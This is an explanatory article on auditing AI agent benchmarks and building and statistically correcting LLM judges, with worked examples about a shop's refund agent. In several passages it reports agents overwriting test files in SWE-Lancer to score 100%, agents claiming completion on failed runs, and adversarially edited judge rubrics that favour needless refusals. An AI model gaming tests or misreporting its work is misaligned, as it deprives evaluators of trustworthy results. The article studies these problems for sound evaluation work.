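SWE-bench (2023) turns past work into tests on a large scale. It gives an agent bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and has it fix the code. The agent succeeds if its code passes hidden tests, including tests the project's developers wrote to check their own fix. The developers weren't trying to recognise every possible solution.

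For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how clear its bug report was and how fairly its tests treated valid solutions, with higher scores for worse problems. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3, or reported another major problem.

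The developers found 38.3% of the bug reports too vague and 61.1% of the tests potentially unfair. One test required the exact wording of a warning, which the project's own developers had settled in a discussion the agent couldn't see. In all, the review removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from keeping easier tasks.

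By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they reported.

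| Main problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests demand features missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full set of 500. The other 362 tasks may also contain flaws, but probably at a lower rate, because tasks whose tests reject correct work are likely to be among those a model often fails. Tasks whose tests accept bad work are more likely to be among those it passes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct fix.

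The first review missed these flaws even though any one of three developers could remove a task. A narrow test probably looks reasonable until someone writes a different correct solution. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report doesn't mention. The name looks natural to someone who knows the official fix, but an agent that chooses another name fails the tests.

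OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. In a separate test, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This is strong evidence that the tasks had leaked into training data, though it doesn't show how many points the leak added to any model's score.

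OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test required two.

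The engineers had to form an opinion from the task itself before reading the automated analysis, which should have reduced anchoring. But they knew they were looking at suspicious tasks, and they didn't review the 445 that the filter had passed. Someone who audited the whole set, quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

Models can still pass some "broken" tasks. For 9.4% of the set, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests let incomplete work through. The other broken tasks, 24.7% of the set, had problems that mostly cause correct work to fail. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but one model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, perhaps by studying the surrounding code, guessing well or remembering the answer.

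### Corrected versions of τ-bench and WebArena

In τ-bench, Cuadron and colleagues found wrong answer keys as well as vague instructions. One key gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the airline's policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. An agent that followed the policy failed. By their estimate, such errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They corrected the keys and added missing details to the instructions. The scores below are averages over three attempts:

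| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 rose 34 points on the corrected airline tasks, moving from last place to first. The original gaps between the models were small enough to be chance, but GPT-5's rise was too large for that. The corrected tasks are also easier in one respect, because the simulated customers give clearer instructions. The comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came from the clearer instructions and how much from fixing the answer keys.

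The errors may also affect Advani's finding that agents claimed completion far more often in failed airline and retail runs than in failed telecom runs. Advani used τ²-bench, which, according to Cuadron and colleagues, inherited the faulty airline and retail tasks but added a new telecom section. If the runs were scored with the faulty keys, some of those counted as false successes had actually succeeded, and the scoring errors explain part of the difference.

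Teams have dealt with the faulty tasks differently. Princeton dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks, which avoids arguments about how to correct them but leaves only 26, so each task is worth almost four percentage points. Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, repaired the tasks instead. Its *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes corrections from an Amazon audit and from outside contributors, including Anthropic. A "τ-bench airline score" can now refer to at least four sets of tasks, so it means little without a version.

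*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks. It clarified instructions, corrected answers and replaced crude text matching, which had missed many successes. When a task changes something on a website, the new checks examine the stored data. For one agent, the revision reduced wrongly rejected successes by about 11%.

The revision also catches failed runs that used to pass. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of an agent that must retrieve some data but only opens the page where it appears. The original check passed this agent because it tested only the page address. Agents must now state what kind of task they performed and return their answer in a fixed format. The scoring program can then treat "Jan" and "January" as the same month without an LLM judge. An agent that does the job but gets the format wrong may still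 fail, so the set now partly tests whether agents follow formatting instructions.

A smaller audit shows how faulty scoring can distort a decision about an agent's design. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, tested GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena, then had people review the runs that the original rules had failed. Reviewers trusted the state of the website most, followed by screenshots, the results of actions and the final answer. They never let the agent's own notes override what they could observe. In these two settings, the agent had the same memory aid but different limits on the number of actions:

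| Limit | Passed by the rules | Passed after human review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 | 58 |
| 25 actions | 43 | 57 |

When scored by the rules, the agent completed six fewer tasks if it was allowed more actions. After the review, the difference was one task. In each of the four GPT-5.5 settings, reviewers found 9 to 14 successes that the rules had scored as failures, which raised the success rate by 5 to 8 percentage points. They did not check the runs that had passed for false successes, so the review could only raise a score.

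### Passing without doing the work

Zhu and colleagues also looked for false successes. They developed a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Outcome validity* means that a pass indicates a completed task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, and seven had problems with outcome validity.

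In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks ask for something that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, so the check passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, not far below GPT-5's 45.3% on the original tasks. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, agents could overwrite the test files and score 100% without completing a task.

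The do-nothing problem would also arise if the shop added a test where the customer asks to cancel an order for a kettle that has already shipped. The test should check that the agent looked up the order and gave the right reason for refusing. Pairing it with the original test also helps, since an agent that refuses everything then fails one of the two.

The checklist led to corrections in CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security flaws. One check had counted an attack as successful whenever a certain database command appeared in a log, even if the database never ran it. That error alone inflated scores by 32.5 points.

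### What a set of reported failures can measure

An audit can show that individual tests are wrong, but even a set with no errors may not resemble what users ask for. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 requests a month and gets 9,000 right. Customers report 100 of the 1,000 failures, and the team turns all 100 into tests. It then releases a new version that fixes 70 of the reported failures and none of the others, but breaks 500 requests that used to work.

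| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 100 reported failures | 0% | 70% |
| Success on all 10,000 requests | 90% | 85.7% |

The test score rises by 70 points while the service gets worse. The old version's 0% doesn't measure its success rate either, because the team picked only requests that it had failed. The set also doesn't represent all failures, because customers are more likely to report a missing refund than a slightly wrong one.

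The set is still useful for catching old bugs. If a later version starts cancelling toasters again, the toaster test will probably fail, however unusual such requests are. To estimate overall success, the team needs a separate random sample of requests. With 200 requests and a true success rate of 90%, the estimate would usually be within about four percentage points of the true rate.

A random sample contains few rare cases, though. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example with 950 routine items, 30 borderline ones and 20 defects. A random sample of 100 would include about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Taking 40 of each kind solves that problem, but the team would need to draw on a longer period to find enough borderline items and defects. It would then need to weight the results by how often each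 kind occurs. If a judge is right on 95% of the routine items, 75% of the borderline ones and 50% of the defects, the simple average is 73%, but its weighted accuracy is 93.5%.

Auditing can make an evaluation set less representative of real work. The developers who reviewed SWE-bench removed vague bug reports because nobody can score them fairly, but engineers often have to work from such reports. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calls the resulting set, SWE-bench Verified, a somewhat biased sample of real coding. It also notes that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the fixes in under an hour. A team whose customers write confusing messages should keep some of those messages in its set and accept a reasonable clarifying question as part of a correct run.

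### How evaluation sets age

As agents improve, faulty tests account for a larger share of their failures. Suppose that 5 of 100 tests reject every answer. Those tests cause 5 of the 50 failures of an agent that scores 50%, but 5 of the 10 failures of an agent that scores 90%, so half of the second agent's apparent room for improvement doesn't exist. A team should therefore reread the remaining failures whenever scores get high.

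Leaks are harder to repair, because there is no reliable way to remove an answer from a trained model. OpenAI recommends protecting published test data with passwords and filtering it out of training data, and says it will invest in privately written tests. A shop's private test cases are less likely to leak, and running the agent on the held-back ones can show whether developers have fitted it to the rest.

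A test can also break when something it depends on changes. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, some of which use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered one agent's measured success there by 28 points. Storing a copy of the site avoids this problem only while every part of the copy remains available. *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of the 812 WebArena Verified tasks because its researchers couldn't download the Wikipedia data they needed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page likewise reports results on only the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch AI could validate on its own computers.

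Policies can change as well. If the shop decides to issue store credit for all refunds under $50, the toaster test will fail every agent that follows the new policy. The team then has to change the expected outcome and give the test a new revision number. ServiceNow's tools record such a number for each WebArena task, along with codes that reveal any change to the data or scoring program. They also save the agent's network traffic, so a team can rescore old runs after correcting a check. Rescoring wouldn't be fair in the shop's case, because the agents were following the old policy. The team would have to rerun them with the new one.

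## Experiments in building LLM judges from human labels

Ten labelled examples can visibly improve an LLM judge, but showing that the improvement is real takes well over a hundred. Judges often do better on the labels a team used to build them than on new ones. In *SPEAR*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that one judge had a kappa of 0.82 on the half of the labels that stood in for its tuning data and 0.38 on the held-out half.

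The methods below are ordered roughly by how many labels they need, from fewest to most. Researchers tested most of them on single answers or chatbot conversations, so the gains may differ for long agent runs.

### Examples and corrections in the prompt

The simplest method is to put a few labelled examples in the judge's instructions, each with its verdict and critique. A whole run is long, so for the toaster run the shop might include only the request, the order, the cancellation and the closing message, followed by "fail" and the reason.

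*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a test of this method with 30 samples that people had scored at 0, 0.5 or 1 on several qualities. Software used 20 of them to build examples for the judge's prompt, and the other 10 were the test set. The judge's average agreement with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but with only 10 test samples, a few changed scores could account for that. The judge's bias on completeness fell from 0.12 to 0.08. Those figures match seven and five half-point disagreements among 30 samples, so they probably include the samples used for the prompt.

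A judge can also keep a memory of past corrections. In Databricks' *MemAlign*, an expert comments on the judge's verdicts, and a language model turns the comments into general rules. The system stores the rules and the difficult examples. For each new case, it adds all the rules and the most similar examples to the judge's prompt. A comment on the toaster run might become the rule "check that the cancelled item is the one the customer named". The system could also add the run itself to the prompt when another customer cancels one of several items.

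Databricks gave the system up to 50 examples from each dataset and tested it on the rest. It showed improvement after 2 to 10 examples. On unseen examples, it beat three automatic prompt optimisers at judging whether answers were correct, and roughly tied with them on the other tasks. An update cost about 3 cents and took 40 seconds, compared with $1 to $5 and 9 to 85 minutes for the optimisers. Accuracy often passed 90% on examples the system had already seen, but this is weak evidence of how well it judges, because it had the corrections in memory.

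The company also compared explanations with labels alone on one dataset. Explanations were slightly better with five or fewer examples, and the difference shrank as more examples were added. Because the comparison was per example and an explanation takes longer to write than a label, the advantage per hour of an expert's time may be smaller or absent.

Corrections can go out of date when the shop's refund policy changes, but people can delete or overwrite them.

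### Rewriting the rubric

People and LLM judges can reach different verdicts from the same rubric. When Databricks compared them on notebooks written by a coding agent, the LLM judge was too lenient. A team can often reduce such differences by making the rubric more specific.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* follows an expert who revised a judge of computer-use runs over three weeks and 32 experiments, checking each version against human labels. Kappa rose from near 0 to about 0.7. The researchers' informal estimate is that better rubrics alone produced about half of the gain. Their main changes also apply to the toaster run:

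| Problem | Change | In the toaster run |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric contains demands the user never made | Remove them | The agent loses no points for failing to apologise |
| One mistake costs points several times | Penalise it once | The wrong item explains the $58 refund, so only the item loses points |
| The judge invents criteria to suit what the agent did | Write the rubric before reading the run | "Cancel an item" can't replace "cancel the kettle" |
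| Some criteria cover situations that never arose | Leave them out of the total | A rule about items already shipped doesn't count |

The finished judge accepted between 1% and 8% of failed runs, while two older judges accepted at least 22% and 45%. The older judges ran on older language models, so the new design explains only part of the difference. Because the expert used the human labels to choose each change to the judge, it may do somewhat worse on new runs.

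The researchers then had an AI agent attempt the same job from scratch. It finished in about a day, but its judge levelled off at a kappa of about 0.55 because the agent made small, cautious edits and missed the larger structural changes. When the agent started from the expert's best version, it did better than the expert had. A team could therefore have a person design the rubric and leave refining its wording to an agent.

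### One round of calibration

Suppose the shop wants a judge to catch closing messages that contradict the order record, and its expert has labelled 200 runs for this failure. The procedure below follows the advice in *AI Evals*, but the results are invented.

1. **Split the labels.** The team puts 30 runs in a training set, from which it can copy examples into the prompt, 85 in a development set and 85 in a test set. All attempts at the same task go into the same set.
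2. **Run the judge on the development set.** It catches 26 of the 40 failures and passes 42 of the 45 good runs, so it disagrees with the expert on 17 runs.
3. **Read all 17 disagreements.** The team decides what went wrong in each one:

| Cause | Runs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge repeated the closing message without checking it | 8 | Tell it to compare each claim with the tool results, and add an example from the training set |
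| The log didn't show the final order | 3 | Add the final order to the judge's input |
| The rubric didn't say whether leaving out a problem counts as a contradiction | 4 | Have the expert decide, write down the rule and relabel the affected runs |
| The expert misread an item number | 2 | Correct the label |

4. **Revise and run the judge again.** The team repeats steps 2 and 3 until the remaining mistakes are acceptable or the changes stop helping.
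5. **Test once.** On the untouched 85 runs, the judge catches 32 of the 40 failures and passes 41 of the 45 good runs. The team reports these figures.

Husain and Shankar recommend reading some of the disagreements between the judge and the human labels by hand before trying automatic tuning, since a better prompt can't supply a missing order record or correct a wrong label. They also suggest using a separate judge for each type of failure, because a single judge that checks for all of them is harder to align with human labels.

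Correcting the expert's labels only on disputed runs can make the judge look more accurate than it is, because with two possible verdicts, each correction turns a disagreement into an agreement. The expert and the judge may also have made the same mistakes on the other 68 runs, where they agreed, so the team should recheck a random sample of those too.

A new rule also applies to the test set, so the expert should relabel the affected runs before the final test, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the team then reads the judge's test errors and revises the prompt again, it needs new labels for the next test.

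### Letting software search for a better prompt

Software can also revise the judge's prompt. It proposes a new prompt, runs the judge on labelled examples, measures the judge's agreement with people and keeps the changes that increase agreement. GEPA, a widely used program of this kind, has a language model read the judge's mistakes and suggest revisions. SPEAR, which Lu and colleagues built at LinkedIn, also lets the language model write and run code to look for patterns in the mistakes.

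One LinkedIn judge used five labels to record whether an agent had called the right tools to search its memory. With the original prompt, the judge's agreement with human labels was low (a kappa of 0.20) because it put rare errors into the most common category. SPEAR, a prompt optimiser, found the two categories the judge confused most often and rewrote their definitions, then did the same for the next pair. In one run of each method, kappa reached 0.86 with SPEAR, compared with 0.36 and 0.29 with two other optimisers, TextGrad and GEPA. These scores come from about 50 examples that were also used to choose the prompt.

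The team's cleanest test used a public collection of banking questions that a model has to sort into 77 types. The task doesn't involve judging, but the roughly 231 test questions in each run had no influence on the prompts. Kappa rose from 0.79 to 0.93 with SPEAR and to 0.82 with GEPA, but fell to 0.75 with a third method, MIPRO.

Results can vary a lot between attempts, so a team that makes only one may get a much better or worse judge than average. For a judge that checked job locations in a hiring assistant's output, seven SPEAR searches reached an average kappa of 0.48, but one reported search reached only 0.25 and another reached 0.76.

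The job-location search also uncovered labels that conflicted with the rule. Some examples had the label "pass" even though the assistant had written a meaningless condition, such as commuting distance to "US/EMEA". A search that only maximises agreement with the labels can fit wrong labels as easily as right ones, so a person should look at conflicts like these.

*CALICO* (2026), an annotation system, has several safeguards for such searches. It keeps separate training, validation and test sets with a similar mix of labels, and it returns to an earlier prompt if the validation score falls too far. It also checks whether any validation or test example appears word for word in the final prompt, though a prompt can still overfit to the validation examples without quoting them.

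### How repeated revision overfits

Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts, each giving the right verdict on 80% of runs. If their mistakes are unrelated, the highest-scoring prompt will get about 90% on a set of 50 runs by chance, or about 85% on a set of 200. Similar prompts tend to make similar mistakes, so the top score is usually inflated by less, but the inflation grows as the team tries more prompts.

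The drop from 0.82 to 0.38 described at the start of this section came from a judge of employment types. Each half of the data had only 65 examples, so chance may explain much of the difference. Still, GEPA's prompt scored 0.69 on the held-back half, so it would have been the better choice, even though SPEAR had the higher average on the tuning data.

Revision can also fit a judge too closely to recent cases. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) had judges score streams of 500 chatbot turns and used human scores to revise the judges' prompts six times along the way. After turn 214, they abruptly changed the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring conversations. The table covers one judge model and one type of stream, and compares each judge's average error with that of the original prompt.

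| Period | Only the rubric revised | Prompt rewritten, then examples chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 58% smaller | 51% smaller |
| Just after the change | 12% larger | 21% smaller |
| After the next revision | 11% smaller | 26% smaller |
| At the end | 25% smaller | 27% smaller |

The revised rubric was the better of the two before the change, but afterwards it was temporarily worse than having no revisions. Kleinkop and colleagues think the rubric had become too specialised, though their experiment can't prove that this was the cause. All 12 combinations of method and judge model they tested lost some of their advantage after the change, but all had an advantage again by the end.

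Revising sooner, after a series of recent errors instead of on a fixed schedule, reduced the rubric method's average error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47 on a five-point scale. But the judge received a correct human score after every turn, so a team that labels 20 runs a week would notice such errors much later.

### When a better score hides a worse judge

A revised rubric can do well on the dataset used to check it and still fail on other data. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, studied judges that choose the better of two chatbot answers. They checked each rubric on one dataset and applied it to another. One revision raised accuracy from 68.6% to 70.6% on the first dataset but lowered it from 82.6% to 54.7% on the second, where guessing would score 50%.

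The study's abstract on the ICLR website, where it is titled *When Rubrics Backfire*, describes the edits as seemingly natural and gives the loss as "up to 27.9%", meaning percentage points. The edits did look natural, but the researchers had selected them to do damage, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to the usual result of revising a rubric. When they improved rubrics using only the first dataset, the main judge's accuracy on the second fell in three of the four comparisons, with changes ranging from −4.7 to +2.4 points.

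An overall score can hide such a loss because improvements on common cases make up for new mistakes on rare ones. Suppose the shop revises its judge and checks it on 100 runs:

| Type of run | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cancellations | 72 | 77 |
| 10 disputes about refund method | 8 | 4 |
| All 100 | 80 | 81 |

The overall score improves by one point, but accuracy on refund disputes falls from 80% to 40%. If the shop uses the judge in a department where half of the runs are refund disputes, the judge will be about 63% accurate there. A test set with no refund disputes would not show this drop.

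In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, the revised rubric treated refusing to engage as the safest response. This makes little difference when most questions are dangerous, but it leads the judge to prefer needless refusals when the questions are harmless. People may not notice the problem by reading the rubric, since human reviewers who compared the old and new rubrics without knowing which was which tended to prefer the new ones.

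The usual precautions were only partly effective. In the worst case, a majority vote among three judges reduced the loss from 27.9 points to 25.7, and checking the rubric on an additional dataset didn't reduce it at all. In the other three comparisons, checking on the additional dataset cut the loss by between a third and just over half. A team can protect itself better by labelling some runs from every setting where it plans to use the judge and reporting accuracy separately for each setting. It should also count how many verdicts each revision changes from right to wrong, as well as from wrong to right.

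### Training the judge on verdicts and critiques

Fine-tuning changes the judge model rather than its instructions. The judge reads an example, writes a critique and gives a verdict, and training rewards it when the verdict matches the label. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a judge can reach the correct one through bad reasoning, which training then reinforces. *Counsel* found that even good judges often locate a real error but explain it badly.

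*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that rewards an LLM judge both for correct verdicts and for critiques that resemble human ones. The measure of resemblance was accurate 85.71% of the time, and its errors made training unstable when the researchers did not also reward correct verdicts. In this method, human critiques were a useful addition to verdicts but could not replace them. Good human critiques are also difficult and expensive to collect.

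*EnGRICH* (2026) turns human critiques into criteria and applies them to examples that have only a verdict, so that training can reward good reasoning on those examples too. The paper reports consistent gains on seven benchmarks for reward models, which score outputs for use in training.

### OS-Shepherd: machine labels, with people checking the result

Sun and colleagues trained their OS-Shepherd judges on nearly 100,000 samples with machine-written labels. Several strong judge models read each computer-use run, and the team kept only the runs on which these models agreed almost unanimously, about 85% of the total. Each sample includes a judge's reasoning and verdict. The team then trained the new judge further on false successes that it had identified on some attempts but not others.

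Human labels had a different role. The 1,019 human-labelled runs in *OSReward* had shown that most judges are too lenient and which judges were accurate enough to use as labellers. The team then used the same runs to test the trained judges. These are the results for the smaller one, which has 9 billion parameters:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all runs | 76.7% | 86.1% |
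| Successes accepted | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Failures caught | 59.9% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy on hard runs | 39.4% | 60.2% |
| Hard successes accepted | 97.7% | 66.3% |
| Hard failures caught | 14.1% | 57.6% |

The accuracy gain of nearly 21 points on the hard runs overstates how much better the judge became at telling successes from failures. Most of the hard runs are failures, so a judge can gain accuracy there just by becoming stricter. The average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures caught rose by only 6 points. But becoming stricter was still useful, because the original judge had accepted nearly every failed run in that set.

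Judging all 1,019 runs costs about $1.36 with the small judge, compared with about $100 for Claude Opus 4.8. A larger OS-Shepherd model with 35 billion parameters was no more accurate on the full set but slightly better on the hard runs.

Human labels on this scale would have been very expensive. The training set draws at most two samples from each run, so it covers at least 48,000 runs. At the 47 minutes per run that *OSReward* took, labelling them would take about 38,000 hours. With machine labels, however, a failed run that all the strong judges label as a success enters the training data as a success. The agreement rule also removes many of the difficult runs from which a judge could learn most. A team with a limited budget could have people label a sample of the runs on which the machines disagree.

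The experiment doesn't show whether human labels would have produced a better judge, since the team didn't train a comparable judge on them. The test was also not fully independent, because the team used what it had learned from the test runs to design the training, although none of those runs were in the training data.

Tests on three other benchmarks are more independent. The OS-Shepherd models were the best openly available judges on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, and close to the leading commercial judges on WebArena. These tests measured agreement with each benchmark's scoring program, which can be wrong. Training mainly made the smaller judge stricter on new tasks. Where most runs succeeded, it caught more failures than similar untrained judges, but the average of its two rates was about the same.

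It is less clear how well such a judge would handle an unfamiliar agent. The human-labelled test runs came from agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models, and the training runs included agents from all four families. A stronger test would exclude one model family's runs from the training data and measure the judge on that family alone.

### How many labels a judge needs

Microsoft's user guide *Align judges with humans* says that 10 labelled runs can give reasonable results and that 50 to 100 work better. The feature it describes doesn't support judges that assess whole multi-turn conversations. *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labels for each type of failure, with at least 30 passes and 30 failures in both the development set and the test set. If each of these sets gets 40% to 45% of the labels, meeting those minimums takes about 135 to 150 labels, so 100 isn't quite enough.

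Even then, the test is imprecise. In the shop's example, the final judge caught 32 of 40 failures (80%), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. The original judge caught 65% of the failures in the development set, so the two figures are only weak evidence of an improvement. The team can get a clearer answer by running the original judge on the test set after all revisions are finished and counting the runs where only one of the two judges is right.

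The team would need around 250 failed runs to measure the share of failures the judge catches to within about 5 percentage points. If the agent fails 10% of the time, the team would have to label about 2,500 randomly chosen runs to find that many. Searching for likely failures is much faster, but it favours the kinds of failure the team already knows how to find.

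## How a small human sample corrects a judge's scores

When an LLM judge passes 70% of an agent's runs, the agent's true success rate could easily be 60%. A couple hundred human labels show how far off the judge is, and combining them with the judge's verdicts can give a more precise estimate than the labels alone. The same kind of correction can fail badly when a team compares two systems. In one test, it turned a true 5-point lead into an apparent 33-point deficit.

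### From the pass rate to the success rate

Let θ be the agent's true success rate and p the share of runs that the judge passes. The judge passes a share q1 of the true successes (its recall) and fails a share q0 of the true failures (its specificity). The runs it passes are the successes it recognises plus the failures it misses:

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

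θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to LLM judges.

Suppose the shop's judge passes 70% of 2,000 runs. The team draws 200 other runs at random from the same period, and both people and the judge label them. These 200 runs are the *calibration set*.

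| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| **123 true successes** | 117 | 6 |
| **77 true failures** | 23 | 54 |

The judge's raw success rate is 70%, its recall is 95% and its specificity is 70%. The corrected success rate is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.65, or 61.5%, which is 8.5 points lower than the raw rate.

The size and direction of the error depend on the agent. This judge would report a success rate of 43% for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time and 92% for one that succeeds 95% of the time. Its score is correct only for an agent that succeeds about 86% of the time, where the failures it passes balance the successes it rejects. The judge also shrinks the gap between two agents to 65% of its true size, because p rises by only q0 + q1 − 1 = 0.65 for each unit of θ.

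An ordinary error margin doesn't account for the judge's errors. The margin on the 70% pass rate from 2,000 runs is ±2 points, and the true rate falls outside that range. Lee and colleagues simulated a similar judge, with 90% recall and 70% specificity, 10,000 times at each of 21 true success rates. The usual 95% intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few success rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

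### Subtracting the judge's average error

*Prediction-powered inference* is a second way to use the same labels. It takes the judge's pass rate on the 2,000 runs and subtracts the judge's average error in the calibration set. The judge passed 23 failures and rejected 6 successes, so it overcounted successes by 17 in 200 runs, or 8.5 points. Subtracting that from 70% again gives 61.5%. The two methods usually differ a little, but they agree exactly here because the judge passed 70% of the runs in both sets.

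They also differ in precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the prediction-powered estimate, which can be written as

variance = p(1 − p)/n + [d − (p − θ)²]/m

Here n is the 2,000 judged runs, m is the 200 calibration runs, and d is the share of runs on which the judge and the people disagree (29 of 200, or 14.5%). The first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.0007. The 95% interval is 1.96 times the square root of their sum, or ±5.5 points. With the human labels alone, the variance is θ(1 − θ)/m, or 0.0012, and the interval is ±6.7 points.

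Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample. Judging 20,000 runs instead of 2,000 would narrow the interval only to ±5.2 points, while doubling the human labels to 400 would narrow it to ±4.2.

The judge helps only if its disagreements with people vary less than the human labels themselves. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, there is little variation in the labels, and this judge would make the estimate less precise. A tuned version called PPI++ prevents this, at least with enough labels, by giving the judge a weight λ:

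estimate = human success rate in the calibration set + λ × (judge's pass rate on the 2,000 runs − its pass rate on the 200)

The method sets λ, the weight on the judge's scores, from the data. A weight of 0 leaves the judge's scores out, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. In the shop's case, the best weight is about 0.67.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
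| Judge's raw pass rate | 70% | ±2.0 (misleading) |
| Recall and specificity formula | 61.5% | ±7.7 |
| 200 human labels alone | 61.5% | ±6.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 61.5% | ±5.5 |
| PPI++ | 61.5% | ±5.1 |

The formula that looks most exact gives a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. It estimates recall and specificity separately, then divides by 0.65, which magnifies the errors in both. Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, this formula is always less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that no standard method can beat a well-tuned PPI++ when verdicts are pass or fail.

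Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the judge is worth:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

N is the total number of runs, including the labelled ones, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The shop's ρ² is about 0.48, so its 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate about as precise as roughly 350 labels alone would. At 20 minutes a run, that saves about 50 hours of labelling. Judging all 2,200 runs would cost about $220 at the rate that Sun and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 4.8.

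### When the judge is too weak to help

The denominator of the correction formula, q0 + q1 − 1, is Youden's J, which measures how well the judge tells successes from failures. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often. The formula divides every sampling error by J, so a one-point error in the pass rate becomes 1.5 points when J is 0.65 and 10 points when J is 0.1. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the shop's judge passed only 25% of an agent's runs, the corrected rate would be −8%.

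A judge can be accurate and still have a low J, because a judge that passes nearly everything is usually right about an agent that nearly always succeeds. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions. Correcting its verdicts with the recall and specificity formula would still take four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of answers directly. Only six of the 56 pairings of a model and a judge needed fewer labels than direct checking, and none did in a second set of questions with images.

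Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge equally good on successes and failures must be right at least 85% of the time before the formula can beat human labels alone, even with unlimited judged runs. At 90%, a judge helps only for agents with success rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough. The best judge in *OSReward*, with rates of 91% and 89%, would be good enough for many agents.

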